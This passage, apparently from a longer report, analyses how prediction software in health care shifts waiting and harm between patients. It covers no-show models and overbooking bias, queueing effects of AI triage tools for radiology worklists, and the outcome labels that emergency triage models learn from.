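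Samorani and colleagues also tried methods that did not use race, but these lost either some fairness or some efficiency. Removing socioeconomic factors from the data did not eliminate the gap, probably because other records, such as past attendance, contain much of the same information. If the predictions are accurate, a group that misses more appointments will have higher predicted risks on average, whichever variables the model uses. A clinic could make the predictions less precise until the groups' predicted risks were similar, but it would then double-book more people who do turn up. Shannon Harris, a co-author, described the same trade-off in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, a Virginia Commonwealth University interview about the paper.

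The paper's ethical argument is that Black patients often miss appointments because of obstacles that past discrimination helped to create, such as poor transport, and that a worse slot penalises them for it a second time. *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani's earlier summary of the work, suggests that long waits could also make patients less engaged with their care and so lead to more no-shows. Past no-shows raise a patient's predicted risk, so these patients would be double-booked more often. This loop is a plausible hypothesis about how patients will behave, but the 30% figure is not evidence for it.

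### One hospital system refuses to overbook

The best-known commercial example is the no-show model built into the electronic records software of Epic, a large American supplier. Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina of the University of California, San Francisco, examined it in a 2020 case study. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, the model's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and the team feared that overbooking on this basis would systematically divert care from already marginalised people.

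The team rebuilt the model without the personal characteristics but concluded that this was not enough, since the inputs still included past no-shows. A patient may have missed earlier appointments because an employer would not allow time off. So the team decided that the hospital system would use the predictions only for measures that help patients attend. After the hospital system introduced the revised model in 12 clinics, no-show rates were 9% lower on average than in the previous year. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the model.

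The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) describes an argument by Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski, professors at Case Western Reserve University, that unintentional discrimination of this sort may violate federal civil rights law. A clinic's lack of intent to treat anyone worse might therefore not be a defense.

### Calling the patient instead

Several trials have tested using no-show predictions to help patients attend. Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, in *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, reviewed eight controlled studies, seven of them randomised. In three trials, staff phoned patients whom a model had flagged as likely to miss their appointments. The median relative risk of a no-show was 0.61 (range 0.49 to 0.75), a 39% reduction compared with usual practice. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this evidence. An extra text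 message had a much smaller effect, with a relative risk of about 0.91 in a trial of 158,669 appointments.

Another trial tested a patient navigator at an American hospital's cancer service. The navigator called the fifth of patients at highest risk of missing appointments, answered their questions and helped with problems that might stop them from coming. Patients missed 7.2% of appointments, against 13.1% under usual practice. The benefit was statistically significant for English speakers but not for speakers of other languages, and for patients with commercial insurance or Medicare but not for those on Medicaid or paying for themselves. Some of these groups may have been too small to show an effect, but the results suggest that help can miss the people with the most obstacles.

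No-shows can fall without more patients seeing a doctor, because someone who cancels in advance doesn't count as a no-show. The navigator's calls raised cancellations by 16%. An early cancellation lets the clinic give the slot to another patient, but the person who cancelled may be no closer to treatment. Oikonomidi and colleagues concluded, from the one trial with usable evidence, that phone calls probably do not increase attendance. The no-show rate is a proxy too, and a clinic that wants to know whether it is helping patients should count the appointments they keep.

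A later trial at MetroHealth, an American health system that serves many poor and uninsured patients, found that phone calls narrowed the racial gap in no-shows. Staff called patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%. Flagel reports no-show rates of 33% with the calls and 36% without them. Among Black patients, the rates were 36% with the calls and 42% without them. A member of the team said minority patients were more likely to pick up the phone (Medical Xpress, 2023). The clinic used predictions from Epic's model to choose whom to call, whereas an overbooking program would have used them to choose which patients would share a slot.

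### What happened in an English hospital trust

Ordinary services have found this harder. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) followed nine outpatient services at an English hospital trust that piloted an American model for predicting no-shows in 2024. Staff were to phone patients, starting with those at high risk of missing their appointments, and offer help such as transport or an interpreter.

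In the first phase, nine services called between 3% and 39% of eligible patients. Non-attendance fell significantly in three of them, but all three were also trying other ways of reducing it. The largest fall was from 10.0% to 7.2%, in a service that called 39% of patients. In the second phase, the same service called only 8%, and non-attendance rose to 10.3%. The calls seem to have had an effect, but non-attendance barely changed in another service that also called 39%, and the second phase extended into the summer holidays. Of the four services in that phase, one had a significant fall in non-attendance, from 20.4% to 19.1%.

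The researchers also watched staff make the calls. Most calls were quick reminders, some as short as 20 seconds, and staff rarely used the script that offered support. Some openly avoided patients who did not speak English. All three observers noticed staff who seemed to skip names on the list that were not obviously British. The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the model because of concerns about bias, but the staff making the calls then reintroduced some of that bias.

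Patients often told the callers that they had tried and failed to cancel by phone or email. If the hospital records such a patient as a no-show, the label is wrong and can raise that patient's predicted risk next time.

### How good are the predictions?

Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, tested the first version of Epic's no-show model on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in Texas, where patients missed 23% of appointments. More than 142 healthcare organisations use the model. Its AUC was 0.58, which means that if you picked one patient who missed an appointment and one who didn't at random, the model would give the first a higher risk 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

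The average prediction was almost exactly right, but the model overestimated the no-show risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk patients. Double-booking high-risk patients would therefore cause more waiting than the model predicted. If the unreliable pair in the four-patient example really attended 70% of the time, double-booking them would cause 9.8 minutes of expected waiting, not 7.2, and each one who came would wait 7 minutes on average.

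The model also predicted about 14% fewer no-shows among Black patients than occurred. A clinic that used it to choose whom to call would miss some Black patients who needed a reminder. If the clinic used it for overbooking instead, the same error would spare some Black patients a double-booked slot. A test of accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a prediction error hurts a group, because that depends on how the clinic uses the prediction.

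Agovi and colleagues still found a modest benefit over calling everyone or no one if the clinic called patients whose predicted risk was above a cut-off between 20% and 30%, but they calculated this from the model's predictions. As of October 2026, Flagel knew of no study that had directly compared targeted reminders with reminders for all patients. The calls probably work, but it is not clear how much the model adds.

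### A program that learns to double-book

Newer schedulers can learn their own booking rules. Amalina and An (2026), in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on simulated clinics based on 101,532 appointment records from a healthcare provider in the Middle East. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward, which is its objective. For each request, this program could book the patient alone, double-book, or refuse if no slot was available. The reward was

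R = α × U + β × D + γ × B

Effective slot utilisation, U, is 1 if exactly one patient attends a slot and 0 if nobody or two patients attend, so a slot in which a doctor manages to treat two people scores the same as an empty one. D applies to double-booked slots and is 1 if only one of the two patients comes and 0 if both do. B is highest when the no-show predictions give an expected attendance of exactly one patient for a slot.

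D comes closest to representing a patient's interest, because when two patients arrive together one of them usually has to wait. But it counts every collision the same, no matter who waits or for how long. Amalina and An left waiting times out of the model and suggest adding them in future work. The reward also has no term for urgency or for how long a patient has already waited for an appointment. The records included the reason for each visit, which helped predict no-shows, but the reward does not favor earlier appointments for patients with worrying symptoms.

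The researchers trained ten versions with different weights and compared them with simpler rules. In nine of the ten versions, between 76% and 79% of slots had exactly one patient attending, compared with 64% when every patient had a slot alone and 68–71% when the program double-booked anyone above a fixed risk. Yet the clinic did not see more patients. Every method scheduled all of the roughly 1,378 requests in each simulated fortnight, and an average of 818 to 853 patients attended under the trained versions, against 849 with single booking. The program probably fitted the same people into fewer slots. A clinic with a long waiting list could use the saved slots, but the simulation had no such list.

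Predicted no-show risk was the strongest influence on the decision to double-book, so this program also concentrates the collisions on patients it expects to miss appointments. The program was also more sensitive to overestimates of that risk than to underestimates. The simulation generated attendance from the model's own predictions, which made them accurate by construction. In the Texas clinics, the real model's errors for high-risk patients were overestimates.

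### Earlier care for someone else

A serious argument for overbooking is that filling a missed slot lets another patient get timely care, though, as *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out, it does nothing for the one who stays away. In the four-patient example, a clinic that refused to double-book would have to make one person wait until the next session. If that session is a week away, 7.2 minutes of expected waiting is worth accepting to avoid the delay.

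*Preventing patient absenteeism*, a study at a US Veterans Affairs clinic, estimated that predictive overbooking could have raised the clinic's use of its capacity from 62% to 97% while only rarely bringing in more patients than it could handle. Trials have not yet confirmed gains on this scale. Oikonomidi and colleagues found three controlled studies of overbooking and had very low confidence in their evidence on attendance. In one, at an Italian MRI clinic, hourly revenue rose by 15% and patients waited about 6 minutes longer, although the increase in waiting was not statistically significant.

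The most encouraging of the three was a randomised trial in an American endoscopy service. Researchers used a model to find appointments with a no-show risk above 45%, and offered other patients a "fast track" place in the same half-day. These patients had no fixed time and risked waiting a long time in the clinic or having to come back another day. In return, they had their procedure within two weeks instead of waiting more than 30 days. Black patients were about twice as likely as White patients to accept. Clinic days ran about half an hour longer.

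In this form of overbooking, the patients who risked a long wait had chosen to do so, and they also got earlier care. In the standard arrangement, the program assigns the risk to people with a high predicted chance of not attending, who may gain nothing from it and may not know they are sharing a slot. The benefit to other patients is a good reason to overbook, but the same people don't have to do the waiting each time. The usual formula also leaves out that benefit, because W counts only waiting after the appointment time and not the time spent on the waiting list.

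## Who is delayed when software reorders the queue?

Emergency departments and radiologists with a list of unread scans cannot set the order of their cases in advance, as a clinic with booked appointments can, because new cases arrive at unpredictable times. Someone has to choose the next case whenever a member of staff becomes free. The simplest rule is to take cases in order of arrival. Software designed to minimize the average wait will instead put the cases that take the least time first.

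### Why the quickest cases go first

Suppose three patients are waiting for one doctor. Two need 10 minutes each and the third needs 60. If the doctor sees the quick cases first, the three patients wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes, an average of 10. If the long case goes first, they wait 0, 60 and 70 minutes, an average of 43.3. The doctor finishes after 80 minutes either way, but a long case at the front holds up everyone behind it.

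Now suppose that each minute of delay does ten times as much harm to the patient with the long case, who may be bleeding internally while the others have sprained wrists. Treating the quick cases first gives a weighted total of 0 + 10 + (20 × 10) = 210. Treating the long case first gives 0 + 60 + 70 = 130, so that order is now better.

The c-mu rule gives the general answer. If c is the harm a patient suffers per minute of waiting and s is the number of minutes the patient's care will take, the doctor should next see the patient with the highest c / s. (Mu, or μ, is the rate of service, 1 / s.) If patients A and B are next to each other in the queue, seeing A first makes B wait s_A minutes longer, which causes B harm of c_B × s_A. Seeing B first causes A harm of c_A × s_B. A should therefore go first if c_A / s_A is greater than c_B / s_B. In the example, the quick cases score 1/10 and the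 long case scores 10/60, which is higher, so the long case goes first. The long case goes first whenever a minute of waiting harms that patient more than six times as much as it harms each patient with a quick case.

If the program has no information about harm, c is the same for everyone and the rule becomes shortest-first. A designer who leaves out the harm weights in effect assumes that delay hurts all patients equally. *Patient Assignment and Prioritization for Multi-Stage Care with Reentrance* (2024) compares shortest-first with longest-first in a model of hospital care. Shortest-first had the lower total cost when delay harmed every patient equally. Longest-first had the lower total cost when patients with more treatment ahead of them also suffered more from delay, and its advantage tended to grow as more patients arrived.

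### Ninety minutes on average, in any order

Many triage tools for scans do not estimate harm per minute. They flag some cases as urgent, and staff take all the flagged cases before the others. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, use a standard formula for the average waits in such a queue. For two groups and one radiologist, who finishes the current scan before starting another, it is

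W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁) for flagged scans

W₂ = R / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)] for the rest

where ρ is the load, meaning the share of the radiologist's time that all the scans together take up, and ρ₁ is the share that flagged scans take up. R is the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the scan already on the screen. In arrival order, everyone waits R / (1 − ρ) on average.

For example, a radiologist might be busy 90% of the time and need an average of 10 minutes per scan. If reading times follow an exponential distribution, the expected time remaining on a scan is always 10 minutes, however long the radiologist has already spent on it. The radiologist is busy when nine out of ten new scans arrive, so R is 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes.

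| Share of scans flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (arrival order) | – | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 10% | 9.9 minutes | 98.9 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 50% | 16.4 minutes | 163.6 minutes | 90 minutes |

The last column stays the same because of the conservation law, which Leonard Kleinrock published in 1965 and which *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) applies to waiting targets in health care. For two groups, it states that

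ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ = a constant

where ρ₂ is the load from the unflagged scans. *Queues with Small Advice* (2020) expresses the law in terms of unfinished work, which in this example averages 90 minutes. Changing the order changes whose scans make up that work, but the radiologist still has to do all of it.

A hospital can choose a compromise between arrival order and strict priority, but shortening some patients' waits still lengthens others'. *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) explains that, with two groups, every achievable pair of average waits lies on one straight line. The fewer patients the software flags, the less each minute saved for them delays everyone else. If it flags 10% of scans, taking 9 minutes off the average flagged patient's wait adds 1 minute to the average wait for everyone else. If it flags half, the same reduction adds 9 minutes.

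The law assumes that the radiologist never sits idle while scans are waiting, and that nobody knows in advance how long a scan will take to read. It also weights each group's average wait by the group's share of the work. If flagged scans are quicker to read than the rest, reordering lowers the average wait per patient, for the same reason as in the three-patient example.

### An urgent scan the software misses

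When the software under-triages an urgent patient, that patient waits in the slower group. If the software flags 10% of scans, the patient waits 98.9 minutes on average, which is ten times as long as a flagged patient but only about 9 minutes longer than if scans were read in arrival order. If it flags half of all scans, the same patient waits 163.6 minutes, 74 minutes longer than in arrival order. The added delay from a miss depends heavily on how many other scans the software flags, including false alarms.

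Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, combine the two outcomes in a formula for the average wait of all patients with the disease:

W = Se × W₁ + (1 − Se) × W₂

where Se is the software's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags. If Se is 90%, the average is 18.8 minutes when the software flags 10% of all scans and 31.1 minutes when it flags half. Both are far below 90. Urgent patients gain on average whenever the software flags a larger share of them than of patients in general, which even a mediocre tool can do.

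That average is a poor guide to what happens to the patients the software misses. In the 10% case, a developer could truthfully report an average saving of 71 minutes for urgent patients, even though one in ten of them waits longer than before. Those missed patients account for more than half of the total time urgent patients spend waiting.

*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts the c-mu rule to software that makes mistakes. The harm weight for the unflagged group accounts for the urgent cases the software is likely to have missed. The rule can also allow for harm that grows with time. An unflagged scan that has waited for hours can then overtake a flagged one that has just arrived, which never happens under strict priority.

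### Testing the theory on blood clots

Most tools that reorder radiologists' lists look for a single condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 of these tools, and its researchers built a model, QuCAD, to predict how much time the tools save. One example in their 2023 paper assumed 10-minute reads, a load of 80%, and a tool that flagged 95% of diseased patients and about 11% of the others. The predicted saving for diseased patients was about 36 minutes from an average wait of 40. At a load of 30%, it was only a few minutes.

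QuCAD assumes that the radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. In the worked example, where 10% of scans are flagged, this would cut the average wait for flagged patients from 9.9 minutes to about 1 minute, and the other patients would wait about a minute longer.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared the QuCAD model's predictions with results at an American teaching hospital that had introduced a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study covered 11,252 scans from before and after the change. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a saving of 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which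 could easily be chance. QuCAD predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, respectively.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the prediction of 29.6 minutes assumes three radiologists, and the hospital usually had three or four available for these scans. With four, the model predicts almost no saving. The researchers also excluded 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the original number, because the recorded times put the report before the scan. The period with the tool included the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, so other things changed as well. Still, the pattern fits queueing theory, which predicts that moving a scan to the front saves little time when the queue is very short.

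It may also explain why earlier studies of these tools disagree. Thompson and colleagues cite one that found a 12-minute saving for patients with clots and another that found no significant change. In a third, which looked at clots found on scans done for other reasons, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148.

The tool probably delayed other patients at the teaching hospital very little. It examined only one kind of scan, and the study's figures imply that it flagged about one in 200 of all the images these radiologists read. By the conservation law, the other patients would have waited well under a minute longer on average. A shortest-first rule would have been much worse for the clot patients. Their scans would have gone to the back of the list, because trainee radiologists took 12.1 minutes on average to read a scan that showed a clot and 6.1 minutes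 to read images of the kinds the tool did not examine.

### Urgent conditions that no tool looks for

Patients whom no tool flags wait longer when a department installs several tools, because each tool moves more patients ahead of them. To study this, Mastrianni and colleagues extended QuCAD into multi-QuCAD, which simulates a radiologist reading brain scans for patients with a blocked main artery, subarachnoid bleeding or subdural bleeding. For the simulation, they ranked the blocked artery as most urgent, followed by subarachnoid and then subdural bleeding.

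The researchers began with two conditions, blocked arteries and subdural bleeding, and one tool that flagged only blocked arteries. At the setting that saved patients with blocked arteries the most time, those with subdural bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer than they would have in arrival order. When the researchers made the tool more sensitive, which also made it more prone to false alarms, the delay grew to about 50 minutes. Adding a second tool for subdural bleeding shortened the wait for patients with that condition and made little difference to those with blocked arteries.

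Then they added patients with subarachnoid bleeding, which had no tool to detect it. These patients waited considerably longer than they would have in arrival order, and patients with the less urgent kind of bleeding overtook many of them. If every scan takes 30 minutes to read and the load is 80%, the formula above puts their average wait at about 140 minutes, compared with 120 in arrival order. A hospital that measured only the two targeted conditions would have seen shorter waits for both and missed the longer wait for subarachnoid patients. A less accurate tool for subdural bleeding could help the subarachnoid patients, because it flagged more of them by mistake.

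No one has yet confirmed these results in a working hospital. The example may also be too pessimistic, since the accuracy figure for the subdural tool comes from products that detect bleeding inside the skull in general, which would presumably flag many subarachnoid bleeds too. But the same arithmetic applies to any urgent condition that none of a department's tools can detect.

### Faster reports and the date of diagnosis

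The time to a report is a throughput measure, and a faster report benefits patients only if somebody acts on it sooner. This seems to happen in stroke care. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a study in which software that detects blocked arteries was associated with 23 minutes less between arrival at hospital and the start of the procedure to reopen the artery.

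A large English trial found no such benefit for lung cancer. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five hospital trusts. The software moved suspicious X-rays up the reading list on randomly chosen days and marked the images without changing their order on the rest. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34.1, but the median time to a CT scan, usually the next test, was 53 days in both groups. The median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within the range of chance, and cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

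Thirteen hours is a small part of a 46-day wait, and the hospitals had little spare capacity for CT scans and appointments. An earlier study by some of the same researchers changed more of the process. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

Even the 13-hour gain may be an overestimate. The trial randomised whole days, but X-rays often waited about two days for a report, so X-rays from different days probably shared a reading list. A flagged X-ray from a prioritised day could then overtake one from an ordinary day, and part of the gain would come from longer waits in the comparison group.

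Of the 558 people in the trial who were diagnosed with lung cancer, 55 had X-rays that the software had classed as normal. Radiologists had also reported 33 of these as normal, so the cancer may not have been visible on all of them. But radiologists saw something abnormal on the other 22, and on prioritised days X-rays like these would have stayed behind the flagged ones.

Reordering the queue need not make anyone wait longer if staff also work faster, because the conservation law applies to a fixed amount of work. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays in arrival order and then, after a four-week break, report them again in an order set by AI, which also helped to write the reports. The median time spent on each report fell from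 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The median turnaround, counted from the start of the reading session, fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical cases. Even for normal cases, at the back of the queue, it fell from 672 minutes to 64.

The size of the gain is doubtful. The average time spent on a report fell by 77%, but average turnaround fell by 91%, so something besides faster reporting must have changed. The radiologists did the first session as part of their routine work and the second on a saved set of images, which may account for some of the difference. Only 28 of the X-rays were critical. The hospital introduced the new order and the writing tool together, so we can't separate their effects from this study, but reordering alone would not have shortened the wait for normal X-rays.

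### A simulation in which arrival order treats more patients

Software can also change the order of care by deciding which staff member takes which task. Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *From Coordination to Personalization*, simulated a small emergency department with three doctors, nine beds and two nurses, one good and one slow. The nurses' only task was inserting intravenous lines. Under one policy, they took requests in order of arrival. Under the other, which the researchers call a trust model, each nurse assessed their own performance, and the slow nurse left the harder insertions to the good one. The table shows averages over 60 simulated shifts per policy.

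| Per shift | Arrival order | Trust model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 33.2 | 22.2 |
| Time nurses took beyond the expected duration of tasks | 263 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Time patients spent waiting for a nurse | 6,453 seconds | 7,096 seconds |

Taking patients in arrival order got 50% more of them treated than the trust model did, but with four times as much "damage", the researchers' term for the time in the second row. They conclude that the trust model puts safety ahead of efficiency. That conclusion depends on counting a slow insertion as damage but not the wait before it. The wait per patient treated was about 320 seconds under the trust model and 194 in arrival order. In the program's code, the slow nurse exceeds the expected time on the harder insertions by at most 10 seconds. The trust model therefore made patients wait about two minutes longer on average to avoid overruns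 of a few seconds.

The trust model's order could still be the right choice if a second of overrun during the insertion does much more harm than a second spent waiting for it. If the two are weighted equally, arrival order has the lower total, at 6,716 seconds against 7,161. The trust model does better only if a second of overrun is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a second of waiting, and Lygizou and Kalles do not estimate that ratio.

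The simulation shows that a count of patients and a measure of harm can favour opposite policies, and that the favoured policy can change again depending on which kinds of delay the measure includes. It does not show whether arrival order is dangerous in a real department. The program makes one nurse slow by design, so keeping that nurse away from the harder tasks was bound to reduce overruns. It also does not rank patients by urgency, so it does not compare arrival order with triage. Lygizou and Kalles describe their findings as illustrative. The simulation also leaves out anyone waiting for a bed, because a new patient appears only when a bed becomes free. The eleven extra patients whom arrival order would have treated never arrive under the trust model, so their waiting counts as zero.

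## What do emergency triage models learn to predict?

The c-mu rule needs an estimate of the harm each patient suffers per minute of waiting, and no hospital records that number. Developers of emergency triage models therefore use labels that hospitals do record: the urgency level a nurse assigned, the tests and treatments a patient used, admission to a ward, intensive care and death. Each label is related to urgency but also reflects other things, so models trained on different labels can rank the same patients differently.

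### The nurse's urgency level and the resources behind it

A model trained on the triage levels nurses assigned learns the nurses' mistakes along with their skill. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a 2023 audit that compared the Emergency Severity Index levels of 5.3 million adult visits with the care each visit turned out to require. Nurses ranked patients too high in 28.9% of visits and too low in 3.3% (176,131). About a third of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention did not get the most urgent ranking on arrival. Nurses under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients, and patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often than others. A model that reproduced these levels exactly would score 100% accuracy against them and still under-triage the same patients.

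The level also depends on where the patient is assessed and who assesses them. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a study based on observation and interviews in three Danish departments, found that staff negotiate triage as they work, influenced by the department's organisation and their own uncertainty. Basu cites an older validation study in which nurses generally agreed with one another and 60-day mortality fell from 25% at the most urgent level to zero at the least urgent. By contrast, *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review of healthcare applications, reports that levels vary greatly between providers and correlate poorly with the risk of a bad outcome. The index may separate the most urgent patients from the least urgent well but do little to sort those in between, and more than half of American patients get level 3.

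Part of the difficulty is that, according to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), nurses choose between levels 3, 4 and 5 by the resources they expect a patient to use, with little regard to the risk of a bad outcome. Someone who needs blood tests and a scan can therefore rank above someone who needs only a tablet, even if the second person is in more pain. A model trained on the resources patients actually used would also have the same problem as the cost score. If doctors order fewer tests for one group of patients than for others who are equally ill, the model will rate that group as less urgent.

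### Patients who are treated and go home

Admission depends on whether anyone at home can look after the patient, as well as on free beds and the doctor's caution. A frail person who cannot manage alone may be admitted with nothing urgently wrong, while someone with a dislocated shoulder or a kidney stone may need help quickly and go home the same day. A model trained to predict admission ranks patients too low if they need quick treatment but not a hospital stay. If the hospital was often full when the records were made, the model will also underestimate the urgency of borderline patients whom doctors sent home for lack of a bed.

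Admission is a good label for planning beds. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* gives early bed requests as one reason to predict it, and notes that the Emergency Severity Index has a different main purpose, prioritising care. It is a mistake to use the same admission prediction to decide who sees a doctor first.

### Patients whom prompt treatment saves

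Intensive care and death seem closer to need than hospitalisation does. In *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) trained models on American survey data to predict critical care and hospitalisation from information available at triage. But intensive care also depends on free beds and on how aggressively clinicians decide to treat, and death is common among patients at the end of life whom faster care could not save.

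The larger problem is that these labels record what happened after treatment. A patient may arrive in danger of dying, get the right drug within minutes and never need intensive care. The following invented probabilities show how this affects a ranking.

| Patient | Critical outcome if treated at once | Critical outcome if treated an hour later | Harm from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe allergic reaction | 1% | 30% | 29 percentage points |
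| Pneumonia with advanced cancer | 20% | 22% | 2 percentage points |

The allergic patient should plainly go first. If nurses have always sent such patients straight to a doctor, however, the hospital's records show a 1% risk, and a model trained on those records puts the pneumonia patient first. In symbols, the model learns

P(bad outcome | patient, care as given)

when the waiting room needs

P(bad outcome | patient, delay) − P(bad outcome | patient, prompt care)

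The better a hospital is at rescuing a certain kind of patient, the less urgent those patients look in its data. Partly for this reason, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) does not use admission, intensive care or death as its main standard for judging triage tools. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* argues more generally that triage is not meant to predict outcomes.

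### A triage aid that shortened stays

Using several labels can limit these errors. TriageGO, an AI aid for triage nurses, predicts three outcomes from a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and way of arriving. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) explains how TriageGO turns these predictions into a recommended triage level. A high enough probability of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care) or of emergency surgery leads to level 1 or 2. The probability of admission to hospital guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and can overrule it.

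Under this scheme, a patient in severe pain who will probably go home may get level 4 or 5. This patient will not necessarily wait longer, because many departments send such patients to a fast-track area, and patients at level 3 often wait longest.

Taylor and colleagues evaluated the aid in three emergency departments of one American health system and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025. They reported that after the aid was introduced, triage identified patients who needed critical care more accurately and patients moved through the departments faster. Levin and colleagues used data from the same evaluation for an economic analysis of 170,723 visits in the 180 days before and after each department adopted the aid. The departments adopted it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between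 the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the fall to the aid. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without adding staff or space.

This is the strongest argument that emergency triage can become both faster and more attentive to need. If nurses recognise the sickest patients more reliably and move the mildest cases out of the main queue, both groups can benefit.

After the change, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. By subtraction, there were about 22,770 visits at levels 1 and 2 before the change and 22,720 after it, although total visits grew by several thousand. Perhaps the additional patients were mostly mild cases, and nurses had been rating many others as too urgent. But some patients may also have been wrongly moved to less urgent levels. To find out, someone would have to follow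 the patients at levels 4 and 5 and count those who deteriorated or came back.

The economic analysis did not measure patient outcomes and refers to the 2025 paper for them. It also did not measure patients' experience or what they paid, and it excluded the 2.2% of visits in which patients left before staff had decided what to do with them. It relies on earlier research for the health benefit of shorter stays. The improved identification of critical care patients is evidence of better sorting, but it does not show how many deaths or complications the sorting prevented.

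The study had no comparison group of departments without the aid, and it covered part of the COVID-19 pandemic. Levin and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences could explain some of the change. Three of the eight authors were affiliated with Danaher Diagnostics and a fourth with Radiometer, both diagnostics companies. Hospital revenue rose by $15.4 million, and the researchers' preferred accounting method counted $12.6 million of that as additional operating margin. A hospital could therefore have a strong financial reason to buy such an aid even if its effect on health were small.

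### What an AUC of 0.874 leaves open

The evidence for most triage models is much weaker, usually a test on old records. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) combined four such tests, published between 2018 and 2021. The models predicted critical care or deterioration in adults. Their pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898), which means that a patient who had the outcome would rank above one who didn't in 87.4% of random pairs. Conventional triage had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same studies.

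Suppose one of 20 patients in a waiting room will need critical care. A ranking with an AUC of 0.874 places an average of 12.6% of the other 19, or 2.4 people, above that patient. At an AUC of 0.775, about the average for conventional triage in the four studies, the number is 4.3. The improvement is worth having if the ranking determines who is seen first.

However, AUC is an average, so models with the same AUC can fail in very different ways. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are critically ill. One model ranks all 500 together, just below the top 12.6% of the other patients. A second model ranks 437 of them above everyone else and the remaining 63 below everyone else. Both have an AUC of 0.874. If the hospital treats the top 1,000 patients as urgent, that group includes none of the critically ill under the first model and 437 under the second. If it treats the top 2,000 as urgent, the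 group includes all 500 under the first model and 437 under the second, with the other 63 at the end of the queue. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, but a hospital can't determine where from the AUC alone.

To estimate the effect at an actual cut-off, Ashour and colleagues calculated the errors expected in 10,000 visits:

missed cases = (1 − sensitivity) × 10,000 × prevalence

false alarms = (1 − specificity) × 10,000 × (1 − prevalence)

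Here, prevalence is the share of patients who are critically ill, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. The model missed 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients than conventional triage and raised 45 to 120 more false alarms. That is between about one and ten extra false alarms for each additional critically ill patient found, depending on how the two ranges match up. This could be worthwhile, although every false alarm puts another patient ahead of those who are not flagged.

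These errors are projections, and where a study did not report prevalence, the reviewers assumed a figure, typically between 5% and 10%. They could not use studies that reported only an AUC, so the projected errors do not follow from the 0.874 figure. They expect performance to vary considerably between hospitals, with an AUC between 0.803 and 0.922 in a new setting.

Even a reliable AUC measures only how well a model's ranking matches its label. Patients do better only if nurses act on the ranking, a doctor is free, and earlier treatment helps. In the same review, some models that predicted admission or where patients went next had AUCs as high as 0.93, but they could still rank the patient with the dislocated shoulder too low. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, another review, lists outcomes that matter to patients among the main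 gaps in the evidence.

### One added detail in a patient's record

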